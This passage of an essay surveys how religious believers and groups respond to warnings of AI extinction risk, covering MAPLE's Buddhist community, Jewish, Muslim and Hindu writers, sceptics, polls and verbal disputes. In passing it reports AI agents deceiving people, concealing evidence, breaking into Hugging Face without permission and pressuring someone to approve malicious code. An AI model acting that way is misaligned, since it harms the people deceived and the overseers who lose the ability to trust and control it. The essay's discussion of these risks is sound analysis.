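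These bodies mostly made decisions about things they control. A church assembly can tell its ministers not to let a chatbot write their sermons, but it can't inspect an AI laboratory. Delegates are also more likely to agree about sermons than about superintelligence.

The World Council of Churches addressed the larger danger directly, though in a discussion rather than a resolution. The World Council of Churches' *Panel discussion focuses on risks of AI—and how faith communities respond* (2026) reports that more than 200 people attended an online panel on 25 February about the risks of AGI. The speakers discussed the AI arms race between the United States and China, and whether international rules could restrain it. The panel took place after applications for the institute's grants had closed but before the institute planned to announce the winners in May. If the council is the network in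 the institute's list of grants, it is hard to say which interest came first.

The White House rejected the fear behind both texts. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, reported in October 2025 that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had dismissed the "existential risk" of AI. David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the week before.

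Religious campaigners had more influence on narrower questions. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* describes a network, co-led by Brad Littlejohn, that organised letters from faith leaders against federal preemption, which would stop states from regulating AI. Its members talked privately with the team behind Bannon's podcast and set up a working group that shaped the final text of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions.

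The Future of Life Institute has also worked on AI companion apps. In March 2026 it announced, in an item linked from Hardin's release, that Governor Ron DeSantis had told Florida's agencies to work with it on protecting families from dangerous ones. A politician can support this cause without having any opinion about superintelligence. The fight over preemption matters more for catastrophic risk, because a state that keeps its power to regulate AI could use it on the most advanced models. But keeping that power would not by itself stop anyone from building the machines that the letter's signers told Trump they did not want.

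## Buddhist, Jewish, Muslim and Hindu voices

Some Buddhists warn that AI could end human life, so people can have this fear without believing the Christian doctrine that humans are made in the image of God. Buddhists are the best test of whether that doctrine explains the fear, because they don't believe in a creator whom people could resemble. Judaism is a poor test because the doctrine comes from Genesis, and Islam falls somewhere in between, since the Quran describes people as God's deputies on earth. The evidence from Jewish, Muslim and Hindu writers is thinner, and most of it concerns the ethical use of AI.

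### Soryu Forall's warning

Soryu Forall is the head teacher of the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE), a Buddhist community in rural Vermont. He trained in monasteries across Asia and wrote a book on Buddhism with Chade-Meng Tan, a former Google engineer. In *États-Unis. Le moine qui attend un "dieu de l'IA"*, the French version of an article from The Atlantic, Lowrey (2023) reported that Forall wanted to change the course of AI by creating an "enlightened AI". Many experts listened to him and attended retreats at the monastery.

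In *Cyborgregores & Artificial Wisdom*, a podcast interview from The Soul of AI, Forall said he sees a threat to human existence in people who feel driven to create a superintelligent machine or digital god whatever the consequences. He also discussed the "cyborgregore", his community's name for the collective mind of all AI systems, and possibly building an "Artificial Wisdom" system to temper and direct AI.

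Kyle Hubbard (2026), in *The high-control dynamics at MAPLE*, writes that Forall claims to have read this collective mind during deep meditation and has told residents that AI systems are "definitely suffering". Though alarmed by AI, Forall wants to guide machines because he thinks they have minds, whereas Benanti wants them to remain tools because he thinks they have no souls.

Human survival is not Forall's only concern, or even his main one. Buddhists traditionally regard people as one kind of sentient being among many, and MAPLE's full name refers to life on Earth, not to humanity. Hubbard reports, with a link to a recording, that Forall has described wanting, from age nine to nineteen, to kill every human being to protect other life. Forall later aimed to awaken all beings instead but, according to Hubbard, still considers the earlier aim ethically defensible. If that is accurate, he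 fears AI without treating human extinction as the worst possible outcome. Someone who believed that only people bear God's image would find that position very hard to accept.

### Saints and superintelligence

Hubbard writes that in spring 2023 Forall abruptly narrowed MAPLE's mission to AI and to creating a superintelligence that would "turn the world into a monastery". Some residents and leaders questioned the ethics of this. Forall replied that they were there to execute, not to contribute, and compared them to McDonald's workers, who can flip the burgers or quit.

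In *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*, Herschel, a former resident, describes a plan that relies more on people, in which MAPLE tries to train saints who understand existential risk. On this account, the incentives behind the AI race lead towards disaster, and only people of very unusual virtue and skill could escape them and build a way out for everyone else. Monasteries have long produced a few such people, but the existing traditions are too conservative and premodern to deal with AI. The new saints might solve alignment, spread their wisdom through the technology industry, or somehow end the race. Herschel finds the idea of saints solving alignment mostly silly, considers it unlikely that they would spread their wisdom through the industry, and thinks that nearly everyone at MAPLE understands too little about AI to be useful.

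A former AI fellow at the monastery, commenting under *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*, adds that MAPLE hopes to design a trustworthy religion and offer it to "cyborgs", people who use AI so closely that it becomes an extension of their minds. The fellow expects cyborgs to become more capable than everyone else, and also lonelier, as more people hand their decisions to algorithms. This is a version of the gradual loss of control that secular researchers describe.

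Training saints could reduce the risk, since a monk who persuaded engineers to slow down would make people safer even if his beliefs about the mind were wrong. A superintelligence built to liberate all beings could learn the wrong aim as easily as any other system. Even if it learned the right one, it would impose one community's way of life on everyone, which most people would also call losing control.

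### Critics, defenders and the years since 2023

Hubbard lived at MAPLE from May 2020 to September 2023 and now considers it a high-control group, or cult. He describes chronic lack of sleep, public humiliation and a teacher who told residents, "This is a dictatorship, and I'm the dictator." He accepts that the dangers Forall talks about are real, but accuses him of exaggerating the fear and using it to control people.

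According to Hubbard, others had raised this problem earlier. In January 2022, a resident interviewed eleven former trainees on Forall's behalf and reported that teachings about existential risk and the collapse of society had caused severe distress. Around the same time, Shinzen Young, a meditation teacher who had helped found MAPLE, asked Forall to speak less often to trainees about collapse and apocalypse. Forall attacked Young's integrity in front of the community, and their formal affiliation ended.

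This account is Hubbard's alone, and about half of its quotations come from memory. He also credits MAPLE with lifelong friendships and real spiritual growth, and he regrets having defended Forall to the board in 2022. His weakest figure is a 14% rate of psychosis, based on about five suspected cases among about 35 residents. Elsewhere he gives 35 as the community's peak size, so more people probably passed through in those years, and the true rate may be lower. MAPLE's own terms support a small part of his account. Monastic Academy's *Becoming a MAPLE Steward* says trainees will be expected to follow their teachers' guidance and may have to ask friends and family for donations.

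In *The Case for MAPLE*, Goldenberg (2026) calls the harsh criticisms of MAPLE spurious or confused. Goldenberg has lived there for over five years and plans to leave in a few months, so has little to gain from defending it, but has also served as its head of operations. Goldenberg argues that a basic bias in the human mind perpetuates existential risk, that mainstream researchers neglect this bias, and that spiritual training can correct it. On this view, the world needs a new monastery to apply that training to problems such as AI.

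Even if that diagnosis is right, it doesn't show that MAPLE's training works. Herschel thinks MAPLE traumatises almost all its members at least a little, but that most arrive already traumatised and leave no worse off overall. A reader commenting on Herschel's post quoted a former director of admissions, who values his own time there but thinks "Stay Away" is good advice for most people. A reader who replied to Hubbard doubted that such a community could make good progress on AI safety, or on most other intellectual tasks.

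The community has shrunk since the 2023 press coverage. Hubbard left that September with at least six others, including the executive director. A former resident sent the board a 50-page report with testimony from more than a dozen former members. Two board members resigned, and two of Forall's former students replaced them. Hubbard estimates that the community has about 10 full-time residents, down from about 35.

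He also says that MAPLE now keeps a secret doctrine about AI, records residents' private interviews with Forall, and publicly posts how long each person takes to finish chores. When a New Yorker reporter visited, members issued a newsletter portraying him as an evangelist for the "mainstream cult". But MAPLE has kept trying to reach outsiders. In a press release, the Monastic Academy announced a tour of workshops on meditation and leadership, with events planned for March 2026 in Boston, Montreal and other places.

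### Other Buddhists

Forall has less standing within Zen than an outsider might assume, and his authority rests mostly on personal charisma. He was ordained in a Japanese tradition, but commenters on Herschel's post who know Zen point out that he lacks dharma transmission, the recognition that teachers pass down in a line traced back to the Buddha.

Chris Scammell, another Buddhist who takes the danger seriously, has no evident connection with MAPLE. Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future* (2025) reports that he moved to London in 2022 to work for Conjecture, an AI safety company, and lived in a Tibetan Buddhist monastery. His spiritual practice had developed alongside his "mounting fears about AI", according to RealClearReligion's version of the report. He later co-founded the Buddhism & AI Initiative, which launched publicly in August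 2025 and tries to bring Buddhist principles into AI development.

The initiative's essay *Why Buddhism and AI?* treats alignment as a question about salvation. It argues that developers are racing to create a "godlike intelligence" because they believe that whoever gets there first can reshape reality. A Buddhist would ask what the developers want to be saved from, and whether more power could save them. Someone could accept this criticism of the developers' motives without believing that AI might kill anyone.

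Better-known Buddhists sound much more like the Christian writers. According to the University of Oxford's *Faith meets code* (2026), the Dalai Lama believes the human mind has something unique that no technology will fully replicate. The monk and scholar Geshe Lobsang Monlam developed this idea at a conference that March, calling for AI ethics that combine wisdom, compassion and causal logic, and for an end to AI hallucinations. Neither view is a warning about extinction. The Dalai Lama's belief also conflicts with much of what Forall teaches about AI minds, so there is no single Buddhist account of human uniqueness to compare with the Christian one.

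Buddhism has no single institution that could issue a warning about AI. In Interfaith America's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future*, a Buddhist named Shi says that nobody speaks for all Buddhists as the Vatican speaks for Catholics. She sees no immediate need for one defining document on AI.

### Jewish writers

David Zvi Kalman of the Shalom Hartman Institute hosts a podcast and has noticed how quickly clergy mention the image of God. His essay for the Future of Life Institute, *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say* (2024), presents an emerging Jewish ethics of AI as different from that of other religions. In a post quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *14 mostly Jewish thoughts on the Pope's AI Encyclical* (2026), he argues that Judaism's small size and lack of central authority allow many small experiments in AI theology and policy. Jewish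 Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) reports that he has also argued strongly against letting AI write sermons. He could hold all these positions without believing that people could lose control of AI.

Reconstructing Judaism's *The Power and Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by an AI researcher, comes closer to the safety researchers' demands. It asks whether it is time for a temporary ban, like the one biologists placed on some genetic experiments in the 1970s, until developers are sure they can mitigate the harm. Its main concern is killing. It argues that even in war, a person must be an agent in any chain of events that leads to a death. That principle would forbid even an autonomous weapon that worked perfectly, so the objection doesn't depend on a machine escaping control.

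Rabbi David Bashevkin and the Israeli scholar Micah Goodman went further by signing the joint statement in Rome, which draws a red line against superintelligence. Their signatures show that they take the prospect seriously, but not whether they expect extinction.

The golem of Jewish folklore is a good picture of a dangerous machine without a soul. People make this powerful being from clay to protect a Jewish community, and in some well-known versions it runs wild until its maker stops it. The Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth* recounts that the historian Gershom Scholem applied the name to one of Israel's first computers in 1965. Readers who know the story are unlikely to assume that something must have a soul to be dangerous, though the story isn't evidence about AI.

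That same year Rabbi Norman Lamm asked what humanity's place would be if intelligent life existed elsewhere. He thought Judaism would have to confront the existence of such life if scientists ever proved it. Hollander applies Lamm's reflections to machines in *Rabbi Lamm, Aliens, and Imitating God in the Age of AI*. A believer who can imagine intelligent aliens has already considered whether people could share the universe with other minds and still matter to God, but not whether those minds would be safe.

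### Muslim writers

The Future of Life Institute's Islamic essay, *The Future and the Artificial* (2024), argues that people must remain able, individually and collectively, to refuse AI in infrastructure, products and institutions. A society that had lost this ability would be close to passive loss of control. The demand doesn't require belief in a hostile machine or in human extinction.

By contrast, *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Yaqeen Institute, an Islamic research organisation, treats the spread of AI as inevitable. It proposes a branch of Islamic jurisprudence for weighing the benefits and harms of things that bring both. A scholar could use this method to oppose superintelligence, because everyone's death would outweigh almost any benefit, but would first have to accept that the danger was real. Elsewhere, the Yaqeen Institute stresses surveillance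 of Muslims and the risk that Muslim countries will become more dependent on others as AI changes economies and military power, which are both reasons to get involved with AI early.

Sapelo Square's *Intelligence Without a Soul* (2025) attacks the ambition to build AGI, calling it a rival religion, "AGI-theism", in which a superintelligence made by scientists replaces the God of Abraham. The article draws on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace Silicon Valley's ideas about AGI to eugenics. It objects to a philosophy that would remove supposedly inferior people and leave decisions to machines. The article warns about the aims of AGI's builders, whereas safety researchers also worry that machines will act in ways nobody intended.

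Muslims can also come to the subject through effective altruism, but few have. *Muslims for Effective Altruism*, the founding post of a group by that name, reports that seven of the 2,607 people who answered the movement's 2018 survey were Muslim. The group had about 50 members by 2023, according to *2023 update on Muslims for Effective Altruism*. Its founders wanted to direct zakat, the charity that Islam requires, to the most effective causes, a goal with little connection to AI safety. Some Muslims in the movement have argued that concern for future people and for avoiding extinction has roots in early Islam. A Muslim who took up that argument would face much the same difficulty as a Christian, because Islamic tradition also holds that Jesus will return before the Day of Judgement.

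### Hindu writers

The evidence is thinnest for Hindu thinkers and groups. The Future of Life Institute's *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities* (2024) describes a good future in which AI improves human welfare, protects the environment and advances spiritual evolution. In September 2025 Chinmay Pandya, of the religious movement All World Gayatri Parivar, hosted a conference on AI and faith with the institute in Haridwar. Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, attended. Hosting them shows that Pandya was interested in their views, but not that he agrees with them about extinction.

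Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk, thinks that AI lacks consciousness and that ancient wisdom should guide its development, according to *Monk Explores AI's Potential, Warns Of Its Deeper Implications* (Mohan, 2026). He also told Anis that AI may help with information and training but can't transmit spirituality (*They look like religious teachers. But they're AI — and millions are listening*, 2026). Like many of the Christian theologians, he distinguishes people from machines, but that distinction has little bearing on whether machines could escape control.

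### How the warning reaches believers

Several of the Buddhists who fear AI most learned about it from secular researchers. Scammell lived with two machine learning engineers before he joined Conjecture. Goldenberg met the rationalists, a community closely involved in early work on AI risk, through one of their workshops. Herschel expects the AI race to end the human species because opponents haven't answered the technical arguments, not because of Buddhism, which Herschel thinks is probably wrong.

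Daniel Thorson and Forall already took other threats to life seriously when they became concerned about AI. Thorson, who lived and worked at MAPLE, had been active in Occupy and Extinction Rebellion before he discussed the worst outcomes of AI on the Accidental Gods episode *Giving Birth to an Alien Intelligence*. Forall talks about AI alongside nuclear war, climate change and the loss of species.

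These cases may be unrepresentative, since people who know AI researchers are the most likely to write where AI researchers will read them. A monk in Thailand who came to fear AI without knowing any AI researchers would probably not post about it on an English-language forum.

Doctrine more clearly affects what people propose to do. Ted Peters distrusts human control of AI because he believes everyone is sinful. A Buddhist who believes that training can free a person from delusion has more reason to trust a sufficiently advanced teacher with a powerful machine. MAPLE's hope of creating a wise superintelligence depends on that trust. The complaints about how Forall has used his authority over a few dozen people are a strong reason not to give it.

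## Believers who reject the extinction warning

Many believers have heard the extinction warning and don't accept it. In September 2026 the British newspaper Evangelicals Now asked Christian scientists and thinkers about it and found them divided. A researcher at Anthropic had just put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown, and 70 British MPs and peers wanted an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence.

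Believers who reject the warning doubt that AI will become capable enough to cause extinction, distrust the companies that issue the warning, hold that matter cannot produce such a mind, or think the warning distracts people from harms that are already happening. Only the claim about matter and mind follows from religious doctrine, and it bears on the risk only if that level of capability requires such a mind.

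Believers who expect God to prevent extinction raise a separate objection, which is more about history than about AI. Joseph Mattera makes it in *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (The Christian Post, 2026), but he accepts that people could still cause "enormous devastation".

### Doubts about capability

John Wyatt, a research scientist who belongs to the AI Christian Partnership, told Evangelicals Now that human extinction "seems overblown". But he has little doubt that AI agents can do catastrophic damage to computer and internet systems, especially when malicious people control them. Amodei stressed a similar danger, that within a year a swarm of agents could hypothetically take over the entire internet and cause a financial catastrophe. Wyatt doubts the step from wrecked computer systems to human extinction, which is the hardest part of the argument to support with evidence.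 He gave the newspaper no religious reason for his doubt.

James Spencer, president of the D. L. Moody Center, an American evangelical organisation, doubts an earlier step in the extinction argument. In *Superintelligence May Be Smart, but it Will Never Be Divine* (2025), he argues that there is "no clear, technical path" to exponential growth in AI's intelligence. Companies had expected to keep making large gains by training larger models on more text. When the gains shrank, the companies turned to post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from text, but Spencer expected only incremental improvement from that. He also cited the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who considers large language models a dead end.

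That argument was reasonable in November 2025, though the following year's advances in mathematics and programming weakened it. LeCun may still be right that language models will never reach superintelligence, but a reader who trusted Spencer's account would have expected much slower progress. Incremental improvement can also eventually lead to superintelligence.

Spencer's theology barely supports his scepticism. He writes that an intelligence that cannot fear the Lord cannot be wise, but he denies that anyone must know God to be intelligent. If he is right on both points, a superintelligence could be very powerful and still lack wisdom, which is a reason to worry more.

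Doubts about AI's capabilities don't depend on religious belief. In *Will AI destroy humanity?*, the conservative columnist Lowry (2026) calls ChatGPT a souped-up but mistake-prone version of Google, and thinks people are unlikely to be foolish enough to give AI custody of nuclear weapons. Catholic World Report's *The Artificial God* (2025), which raises other concerns about AI, concedes that people have some reason to find the models mediocre.

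In his Adventist commentary, Jones responds that machines have long beaten people at single tasks such as chess, but the recent breakthroughs are in generality, the range of tasks that one system can do. CARE's *AI dark cloud* grants that AI systems don't currently have access to weapons, but points out that agents can act for their users, for example by buying goods as well as finding them, and could therefore act in unexpected and dangerous ways.

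The attack on Hugging Face weakens Lowry's argument in particular. Nobody gave those agents permission to enter the platform, so people's good sense about what to hand over was no protection. Wyatt's narrower doubt has held up better, because the incidents of 2026 show that agents can break into computer systems and deceive people, but not that AI could kill everyone.

### Distrust of the companies

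Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, told Evangelicals Now that he was "a little cynical" about the companies' sudden enthusiasm for caution. He noticed that it came just as their investments and proposed share prices looked shaky, and that people outside the companies had been calling for caution for years.

His suspicion is reasonable, since such warnings can attract investors, and rules written in a panic might suit large companies better than their smaller rivals. Religious leaders widely share this distrust. For *Resilience, Religion and Robots*, Fenton and Shannahan (2026) interviewed 28 leaders from all the major faiths in Britain, and almost all doubted that large technology companies would put the public's interests before profit. The science writer Philip Ball goes further than Merrifield without relying on religious doctrine. In *We're all going to die,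 but not from AI*, he calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry itself.

Russell Moore gives the most direct reply from a believer in a column published the day after the Evangelicals Now article, arguing that unlikeable executives may still be telling the truth. Merrifield's own remark about earlier calls for caution also helps the other side, because if people with nothing to sell gave the warning first, the companies can't have invented it to raise their share prices. Some insiders have also made sacrifices to speak out. Lowry reports that the September alarm began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused developers of "gambling with our lives".

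Better evidence comes from people who don't work for the companies. One example is the British AI Security Institute's report on Anthropic's model, which a company would be unlikely to choose as publicity. The events of 2026 have given believers more reason to distrust AI companies, but less reason to conclude that the danger is invented. Anyone who thinks a company will put profit before safety should be more worried about what it builds.

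### The claim that matter cannot produce such a mind

David Watts, a biophysicist and materials scientist, told Evangelicals Now that the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "is a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". He has a point about inevitability. If a mind is only matter in a suitable arrangement, engineers who keep trying new arrangements should eventually be able to build one more powerful than any human mind. Someone who believes that the human mind is partly immaterial cannot be sure of this. People who treat superintelligence as certain often assume materialism without defending it.

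The risk argument, however, requires only a real chance of superintelligence. To rule that out, Watts would also have to claim that a machine cannot do the things that make superintelligence dangerous without an immaterial mind. Christians for Impact disputes this premise, arguing that danger does not depend on a soul.

A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, considers it legitimate for people without classical religious faith to fear "the singularity", a predicted point at which AI's growth transforms civilisation beyond recognition, and naive for them not to. The contributor argues that believers can see that AI poses no true threat to human usefulness, because they know that cognition is not the most important human capacity.

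This belief about human worth is a good answer to someone who fears that AI will make people worthless, but it doesn't address the fear of being killed. The machines would behave the same way whatever people believed. So if the evidence about AI justifies an atheist's fear for human survival, a believer needs a reason other than human worth to dismiss that fear.

Several Christians who insist on the difference between people and machines are careful not to base forecasts about AI on it. The Gospel Coalition published an article arguing that AI, as an image of humanity, may "outperform its source" but "cannot out-be it". The essay from Theopolis Institute accepts that AI is highly capable and sets out to uphold human dignity "without anxiety". Patheos' *The Confusion of Mind and Machine* denies that machines are minds and describes language models as imitating people's outward use of language.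 A believer can accept that description and still worry, because an AI agent needs only the outward use of language to pressure a stranger to approve malicious code.

Watts has two other arguments that don't depend on rejecting materialism. He thinks superintelligence could completely replace humanity only by using robots, and robots need electricity, which people lived without for millennia. He also thinks superintelligent robots would learn selfishness from the internet and split into factions, which would probably threaten one another with mutual destruction.

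The point about electricity is a fair reason to doubt extinction, since machines that killed the people who run the power stations would soon stop working, unless robots could already do those jobs. It is a much weaker reason to doubt catastrophe. The world before electricity fed far fewer people than are alive now, and a long worldwide power cut would kill a great many of them. The argument about factions is not reassuring either, because people caught between warring superintelligences would be like the pawns in Ted Peters' chess game with many queens.

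The events of 2025 and 2026 don't refute the belief that minds are immaterial, because no test of a machine's performance could. But the added premise that a machine needs such a mind to plan or deceive has become harder to defend now that AI agents have planned attacks, deceived people and concealed evidence.

### Idolatry, sin and present harms

James McGrath is a New Testament scholar who blogs as religionprof. In *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), he wrote that he was less concerned that AI will "become sentient and rebel" than that people "will treat the work of their hands as divine". A week later, in *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI agents are not Skynet, the system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and directed readers' attention to "the Humans Holding the Keys".

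Elrod (2025), who teaches AI ethics in the Netherlands, develops the charge of idolatry at more length. He compares AGI to the Israelites' golden calf and argues that people crave a certainty that no AI system can give. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports US survey results showing that worry about idolatry is common in churches and that the same people keep using AI.

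David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, also sees people as the source of the trouble. He told Evangelicals Now that since the Tower of Babel, human beings have used technology to seek fame, fortune and security outside God. He finds hype both from companies raising money to build a utopia and from politicians and journalists who fear Armageddon, and he advises caution.

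Other believers have more immediate concerns. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* reports that the alarm in 2025 was mostly about family, relationships, labour and the church itself. The Christian Century's *The price of AI’s techno-religious promises* says people are being asked to sacrifice the environment and workers for AI. Several of the British leaders told Fenton and Shannahan that addictive use of chatbots had already led to self-harm and radicalisation, and many compared AI with social media, which governments took far too long to regulate. These interviews can't show how the leaders rank the risk of extinction, though, because the researchers chose to focus on current uses of AI.

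There is a good case for putting such harms first. They have identifiable victims, legislators know roughly what to do about them, and a government that spends its time on a speculative disaster may neglect them. McGrath's readers could add that people who imagine AI as an all-powerful destroyer are close to treating it as a god.

The little evidence available suggests that the extinction warning doesn't distract the public much. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% of American voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not name AI. The warning might still distract politicians and donors, whom the poll did not cover.

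Idolatry and loss of control can also be part of the same danger, since people who trust a machine as they would trust God will let it make their decisions. Peter Levenstrong fears both. He was sitting in his own church when a former interim head of OpenAI said that humanity was giving birth to a new species. In *Made In Our Own Image* (2026), Levenstrong replies that people are making AI in their own image, and that AI is no more human than people are God. He writes of engineers who "prepare to bow" to what they have built, and cites the Hugging Face breach as news that deserves attention.

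The events of 2026 partly support McGrath. In the British tests, the humans in control had relaxed the safeguards. But the agent used deception without being told to, whether or not it was sentient. McGrath's phrase about AI becoming sentient and rebelling combines two things that can happen separately.

Wilkinson's point about sin is also compatible with the warning, as Ted Peters' later writings show. Pride may explain why people build a dangerous machine, but it doesn't make the machine any less dangerous.

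### Polls of religious people

Pollsters who compare religious groups have tended to ask about AI in general, as in Barna Group's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* and Lifeway Research's *American Churchgoers Sept 2025 AI Report* (2026). YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and The Argument's polling cover human survival, but their headline figures are for all Americans together.

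| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barna Group | 1,514 US adults, November 2025; 442 US Protestant pastors, December 2025 | Whether AI is a threat | Yes: 57% of practising Christians, 57% of all adults, 72% of pastors |
| Lifeway Research | 1,200 US Protestants who attend church at least monthly, September 2025 | Concern about AI's influence on Christianity | 67% of those with evangelical beliefs, 55% of the others |
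| YouGov | 1,101 US adult citizens, September 2025 | Up to three likeliest causes of human extinction, from a list | 12% chose robots or AI |
| The Argument | 3,008 US registered voters, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Americans, published 30 September 2026 | Concern about AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% were concerned |

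The results on survival differ so much largely because the polls asked different questions. Half of YouGov's respondents put nuclear war in their top three, and a person can be concerned about AI without ranking it that high. Quinnipiac also found that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, so McGrath's view of where the danger lies is popular.

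Barna's figures don't show that practising Christians are less worried about AI than other Americans. But Barna didn't specify in its question what AI might threaten, and a pastor who said yes may have been thinking of sermons or jobs. Barna also reports that 19% of practising Christians see both high opportunity and high risk in AI, against 7% of people with no faith, and concludes that people see more of both as they engage more deeply with their faith. But practising Christians are more optimistic about AI than other Americans and about equally likely to call it a threat, so their optimism could explain much of the gap between 19% and 7%.

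In YouGov's poll, 46% of respondents expected the end predicted in the Book of Revelation to happen, in their lifetime or later, but only 14% chose a religious apocalypse as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. Many who expect the biblical end may not think of it as extinction.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked about conscious AI, not dangerous AI. Members of the public who were more religious were more likely to support regulating or banning AI that has experiences, but AI researchers who were more religious were more likely to want governments to encourage it.

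## Which disagreements are about substance and which about words

Believers and secular safety researchers sometimes seem to disagree about AI when they are only using words differently. They also sign the same statements while disagreeing about something important. A disagreement is substantive if settling it would change what someone predicts AI will do, which policy they would back, or what they would count as a good outcome, and verbal if it would change none of these.

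In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers retells an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everybody agrees where the man and the squirrel were, so drawing this distinction settles the argument.

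Chalmers adds that the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive one between another, depending on what they already agree about. He also points out that the words in a law or contract can have serious consequences.

The test used here is cruder than his account, on which a dispute is verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. Two theologians might mean the same thing by every word and still disagree about whether God creates each soul directly, even though settling the question would not change either's opinions about AI. Their dispute would count as verbal under the test. That misdescribes the theology, but it does show that people working on AI risk can ignore the question.

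| Dispute | Changes forecasts? | Changes policy? | Changes what counts as a good outcome? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are machines "really" intelligent? | No | No | No | Verbal, until someone infers a limit on what machines can do |
| 2. Does lacking a soul limit capability? | Yes | Yes | No | Substantive |
| 3. Could people owe AI systems moral consideration or rights? | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Substantive |
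| 4. Could replacement by worthy successors be acceptable? | No | Yes | Yes | Substantive |
| 5. Is extinction bad chiefly because of the future people it prevents? | No | Yes, unless the risk is very high | Yes | Substantive |
| 6. Whose values should alignment serve? | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Substantive |

### Real intelligence and the limits of machines

Suppose Pope Leo and his secular critic Olle Häggström had to discuss AI without the word "intelligent", or "understand", which caused the same trouble in the encyclical. Leo could still say that a machine feels nothing and does not know from within what love is, and Häggström that machines solve problems that used to require a thinking person. Both statements can be true, and someone could accept both without changing any forecast.

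People who define superintelligence differently can seem to disagree about what machines will be built. Ted Peters calls superintelligence unlikely, but he defines it as requiring a self. A researcher who defines it by performance might call it likely while expecting the same machines as Peters.

The definition of superintelligence would matter in a statute. If legislators prohibited superintelligence and a court adopted Peters' definition, a company could argue that the ban did not cover a system that outperformed everyone at everything, because the system had no self. The October 2025 statement avoids this problem by defining superintelligence by what it can do, and a theologian can accept that definition for legal purposes without conceding anything about minds.

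People who say that machines aren't really intelligent often conclude that machines will never be able to do some particular thing. This conclusion follows only if the thing requires real intelligence, which is the same claim as in the dispute about souls and capability. Only believers who include that claim have made a forecast, and events can refute it.

In November 2026 events tested one version of it. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians have a formula for roughly how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of that number. It was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and solving it seemed to require deep understanding as much as any task did.

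On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as experts had formally stated it, and several checking programs written in different languages had accepted it.

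Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, responded that the Riemann Hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He added that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a solution in 2035 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

A believer can reply that a person with a soul took part. Alpöge says he chose the direction of the search, moving from an easier setting to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) that Claude supplied an important step near the end. So the proof doesn't show that a machine could have produced it alone, and perhaps all the understanding was Alpöge's.

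The length of the proof is a problem for that reply. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take nearly a year and a half, so Alpöge cannot have thought through most of the detail. Torres also cites a Quanta article that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The same article predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. If machines understand nothing, as many believers hold, then nobody yet understands the whole proof, even though it is correct.

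Mathematics is a favourable case for machines, though, because a program can check the answer. Yudkowsky claimed only that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". No program can check in advance whether a speech will calm a frightened country, or whether a general is bluffing. A believer could still hold that this kind of judgement requires a soul. The deceptions in the British AI Security Institute's tests count a little against that, but they were fairly crude. Yudkowsky worries that developers can also test improvements to AI itself, and that machines may thereby get better at tasks that can't be tested this way.

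Anyone who argues that some tasks require a soul should name those tasks before a machine attempts them. Otherwise, they can respond to each success by saying that the task never required one.

### What people might owe to machines

Benanti wants the law never to grant AI systems rights. His stated reason is that only those capable of duties and moral reflection should have rights. Taken literally, this would exclude newborn babies, and no Catholic priest believes babies have no rights. Benanti could answer that a baby is the kind of being that grows into moral reflection, but a machine might also develop it, so he has to appeal to the soul.

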